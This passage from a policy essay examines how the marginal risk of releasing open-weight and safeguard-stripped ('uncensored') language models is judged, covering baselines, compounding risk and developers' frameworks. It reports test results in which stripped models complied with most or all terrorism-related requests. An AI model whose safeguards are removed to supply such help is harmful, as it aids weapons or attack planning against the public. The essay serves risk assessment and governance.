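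Passing the test does not settle whether to release a model, either. Kapoor and colleagues say the test does not weigh the added risk against the benefits and cannot account for risks nobody has thought of.

Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3, and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, use the test in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). The framework recommends comparing each new open model with existing tools and closed models. A model that surpasses the best closed ones should get the most intensive testing and an outside audit. One that matches them needs standard tests, and one well below them needs only a simplified evaluation.

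They also want developers to attack their own models before release to find out what others could turn them into, and to release the weights without restriction only if the risk would stay broadly acceptable even for uncensored versions. If a developer has honestly tested an uncensored version and found the risk acceptable, that result gives some support to someone who publishes one, and it is better evidence than the number of uncensored models already available. But a developer who expects others to remove a model's safeguards hasn't given them permission to do it.

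### The baseline decides the answer

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a person of modest skill has a 10% chance of committing a certain crime with web search alone. The chance is 12% with an ordinary open model, 15% with the uncensored models already online, and 15.1% with a new one.

| What the new model is compared with | Chance of success with that alternative | What the new model adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
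| Web search | 10% | 5.1 points |
| The same model with its refusals | 12% | 3.1 points |
| Other uncensored models | 15% | 0.1 points |

All three results are correct, so a critic and a publisher can agree on every fact and still report marginal risks that differ by a factor of 51. The right baseline depends on the decision. A developer deciding whether to release the first open model of its kind should compare it with a world that has only web search and weaker models. A government considering a rule against all uncensored models should compare them with ordinary models, which would remain under the rule. A single publisher can withhold only his own model, so the last row comes closest to what would happen if he did, and the official method supports him on this point.

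Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, object to relying on that last comparison. They accept that comparing a new model with others can be useful. But models without adequate safeguards are already widespread, and if developers may use these as the baseline, the least careful publishers set the standard for everyone. Raman and colleagues call it "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy" to base decisions about open releases on comparisons with earlier ones.

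Their objection is about policy. It shows that a regulator should hesitate to approve releases based only on the table's figure of 0.1 points, but it doesn't show that the figure is wrong. An individual publisher could accept the objection and still maintain that his own release adds 0.1 points.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that it is often unclear whether the existing risk should include models from the same company or only those of its competitors. If a company may count its own models, each release lowers the apparent risk of the next. By his last release, the producer of 192 uncensored originals could have counted his previous 191 as part of the existing risk.

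### What the tests have found

Comparisons with web search are the most common, and two recent ones seem to conflict. In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, a counter-terrorism organisation, reported a pilot test of 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. It graded nearly 2,500 answers to requests for help with terrorism. To allow for what was already public, the testers used software to run equivalent web searches, gathered what a competent person could have found in a similar time, and graded the difference between that and the model's answer.

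About a third of the answers gave real help beyond an ordinary search. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models produced at least one answer that went beyond public sources, and nine gave accurate, usable instructions. Because each model gave about 90 answers on average, "at least one" is an easy threshold to meet, though a single correct answer may be all a terrorist needs.

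Two of the 27 were stripped models that other people had made and posted publicly. They complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Average compliance across all 27 was 17% when the request stated a harmful purpose and 42% when the user claimed to be a researcher. A misuser who is honest about his aims therefore gains more from an uncensored model (72 to 83 percentage points) than one who lies (47 to 58). These gaps are rough because the averages include the two stripped models and cover many different base models.

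The pilot probably exaggerates how much uncensoring helps a persistent user, because the testers asked each question only once, whereas a real user can rephrase after a refusal. Compliance is also not evidence of competence, since a small uncensored model may answer every question and get most of them wrong.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 had access to the internet and leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, while the other 76 had the internet without AI. For eight weeks, both groups attempted laboratory tasks that together stand in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

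Four people with the models (5.2%) and five people without them (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference well within what chance would produce. People in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The models ran without their safety classifiers, which are filters that companies place around a model, so those filters can't explain the result. The models may still have refused some requests.

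Too few people finished for the trial to rule out a benefit from the models. It had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with the models did better on most individual tasks, and a later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that the models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times (a hindrance) to 2.62 times. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial as a worst-case estimate, partly because models and people's skill in using them have been improving.

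The results of the pilot and the trial are compatible. A model can write better instructions than a search engine finds, and a beginner can still fail to carry them out because he lacks the manual skill or can't spot the model's mistakes. Both results are probably less relevant to fraud or harassment, where success depends mostly on the text the model writes.

The trial gives the individual publisher some reassurance about the most frightening kind of misuse, at least with the models of mid-2025. It supports the claim that models add little to what is already on the web, which is different from the claim that one more uncensored model adds little to the existing ones. Neither study compared a new uncensored model with those already available, beyond showing that two stripped models differed by 11 points in how often they complied.

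### How 35 small steps double a risk

The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* warned of a "boiling frog" problem, named after the story of the frog that doesn't notice the water slowly heating up. If assessors compare each release only with what came just before, they can approve a long series of small increases in risk that add up to a total they would not have accepted in one step.

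Suppose a regulator allows any release that adds no more than 2% to the risk left by the last one, and each release adds the full 2%. After 35 releases, all of them allowed, the risk is 1.02³⁵ times the starting level, or almost exactly double. If the regulator had always measured the 2% from the starting level, it would have rejected the second release, because the total by then was 4.04% above that level.

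The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published that February, no longer uses the boiling frog analogy in its chapter on open-weight models, but it still warns that successive increases in risk can compound into a large one even if each release looks acceptable. It is also more cautious about assessing marginal risk, which it calls "one approach" and describes as complex in practice. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) uses the analogy again and adds that companies use different baselines, which makes a gradual rise in risk harder to detect.

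That paper also points to a similar rule in European transport, where a new system must bring no more risk than the best existing ones. This is stricter than a 2% allowance because it permits no increase. The rule suits railways better than models because a new signalling system usually replaces an old one, so the total risk should not rise if the new system is at least as safe. When a new uncensored model is released, the old ones stay online.

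A developer releases a handful of models a year, but publishers of uncensored models have recently posted about 338 originals a month, or 35 in roughly three days. If each added 2%, misuse would grow about 800-fold in a month, which is implausible, so the average release must add far less. But at that rate, an average of only about 0.017% per release would double the risk in a year.

A publisher can reply that his release adds no misuse at all, rather than 2% or 0.017%. If so, the objection about accumulation doesn't apply, because any number of such releases would also add none. The objection does apply to a publisher who admits that a few people might not have found a substitute but calls the difference too small to matter.

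Nobody can reliably tell these two cases apart by experiment. To detect a 2% relative improvement on the 6.6% success rate that Hong and colleagues found without AI, a similar trial would need roughly 440,000 people in each group, with the usual one-sided 5% test and an 80% chance of detection. So if a publisher says that no study has found any added risk from a release like his, that is weak evidence that the release adds none.

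Percentages can mislead in the other direction too. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stating increases in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. Doubling a very rare form of misuse might matter less than adding 1% to a common kind of fraud.

### A fixed baseline or a ceiling

The usual remedy is to fix either the baseline or a ceiling on total risk. Assessors can fix the baseline by, for example, always comparing new models with web search as it was in a given year. The January 2025 report proposed a ceiling. Companies or regulators would have to settle on a stable level of tolerable risk before measuring marginal risk. With a ceiling 50% above the starting level, the first 20 releases in the example would pass and the 21st would fail.

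Tse and colleagues combine the two kinds of test. They would use a comparison with existing models to decide how closely to examine a release, but a model that crosses a red line, such as a specified ability to help with biological or cyber attacks, should not be released, no matter how many competing models are available. Developers should also periodically review whether the whole series of releases has changed what is acceptable.

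Both remedies can block a release that changes nothing. When the fixed baseline is web search, the fortieth uncensored version of an old model still seems to add about five points in the invented table, even though blocking it would make nobody safer. A ceiling rules out every later release once the total has passed it, even an exact duplicate.

This is a fair criticism, but the mistake does little harm in the cases where it occurs, because the 39 other versions will usually serve legitimate users too. A sensible rule would allow a model with a feature that legitimate users need and misusers don't.

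A more serious problem is that a ceiling on the total doesn't show how to get back under it. If existing uncensored models already cause too much misuse, refusing the next one won't reduce it, and better defences may achieve more. The 2025 report noted that stronger defences could keep marginal risk low even as models improve, and Tse and colleagues accordingly let their thresholds depend on how well a society can absorb harm.

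### When a competitor's release lowers the bar

Some AI companies include comparisons with their rivals in their safety frameworks, the documents that describe how they will test dangerous models and what they will do about the results. Under its framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Microsoft considers the "marginal capability uplift a model may provide over and above currently available tools", including open-weight models. The same model could therefore receive a lower risk rating after a competitor releases something similar, although the clause doesn't specify that any particular safeguard would lapse.

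The evaluation objects that this makes Microsoft's judgement depend on how much risk other companies are willing to take. The approach that Z.ai helped to write has a similar effect, since a release well below the best closed models warrants only "lighter-touch measures". A model that would need an outside audit this year might need only a simplified evaluation next year, despite being no less capable. The red lines limit how far the requirements can loosen, provided the lines themselves stay fixed.

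There is a reasonable argument for such clauses. If a rival has already released an equally dangerous model, a company that holds back loses customers and protects hardly anyone. This is the negligible-difference defence applied to a company with shareholders, and it is most plausible when the rival's model is already out and can't be recalled.

The argument is weaker when it rests on a forecast. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* considers what would happen if companies could also count the models they *expect* from competitors, and warns that each company might behave recklessly partly because it assumed the others would. Publishers who race to uncensor a new model, arguing that someone else is about to do it, are in the same position.

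The comparisons can also become circular. "Currently available" open-weight models presumably include uncensored ones, so a hobbyist's release may become part of the baseline for a company's next model. The company can then cite the uncensored model to argue that its own release adds little, and the hobbyist can cite the company's release in the same way when he removes that model's safeguards. The first uncensored version of an exceptionally capable model might change the baseline, though one more version of an old model will hardly affect it.

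Critics want to end this dependence on what others do. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) notes that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to open. It argues that developers should base the release of weights on a demonstrated ability to control the risks, not on precedent or commercial pressure. Anthropic took a related position in July 2026, calling for mandatory safety tests of every sufficiently capable model before release, whether open or closed. Its proposal would exempt weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

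The main advantage of a test like this is that its result doesn't depend on what competitors have done. Anthropic keeps the weights of its models closed, so it would lose less than its open-weight rivals if many open models failed. Even so, a government could adopt the test without accepting Anthropic's view of which models would pass. The rule would have to apply worldwide to work well, as Anthropic acknowledges, because a model released in one country can be downloaded in any other.

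### Developers and hobbyists

A large developer can pay for measurements that a hobbyist can't. It can hire specialists to attack its model, try to strip the safeguards before anyone else does, and run trials with human volunteers. A hobbyist usually measures how rarely the modified model refuses and how much of the original model's ability it keeps. These scores measure how attractive the model is, and good ones are, if anything, evidence that its release makes a difference.

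However, he doesn't need a laboratory to judge an unchanged copy of an existing file, because he knows it can do exactly what the original does. The only open questions are whether the new copy will reach more people or make the model harder to remove. If the model is already easy to find on several sites, the marginal risk may well be close to zero, and an expert assessor would probably agree. But the more his release differs from existing models, the more he needs measurements he doesn't have.

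A company that releases five models a year can look back over all five and notice that the risk has gradually risen, but a hobbyist sees only his own release and a search page of other people's. He can't know how many of those people reasoned the same way, or how their models have been used since. A host such as Hugging Face can see more, because it has the upload dates and download figures for the whole collection. Tse and colleagues consider riskier models tolerable only if both developers and hosting platforms take precautions.

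A developer can set a limit on the risk of its own releases, and some do, although outside checks are weak. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no established way to verify, before a model is released, a developer's decision that its risk is acceptable. Companies that invoke marginal risk are therefore not always much more accountable than a hobbyist who makes the same argument. But they publish their reasoning under their own names, and a regulator can question them about it.

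Only a host or a government can set a ceiling for thousands of separate publishers, but a hobbyist can set one for himself, such as refusing to be the first to uncensor any model with a demonstrated ability to break into well-defended software. He would give up very little, since most of the models that hobbyists alter are far less capable than that.
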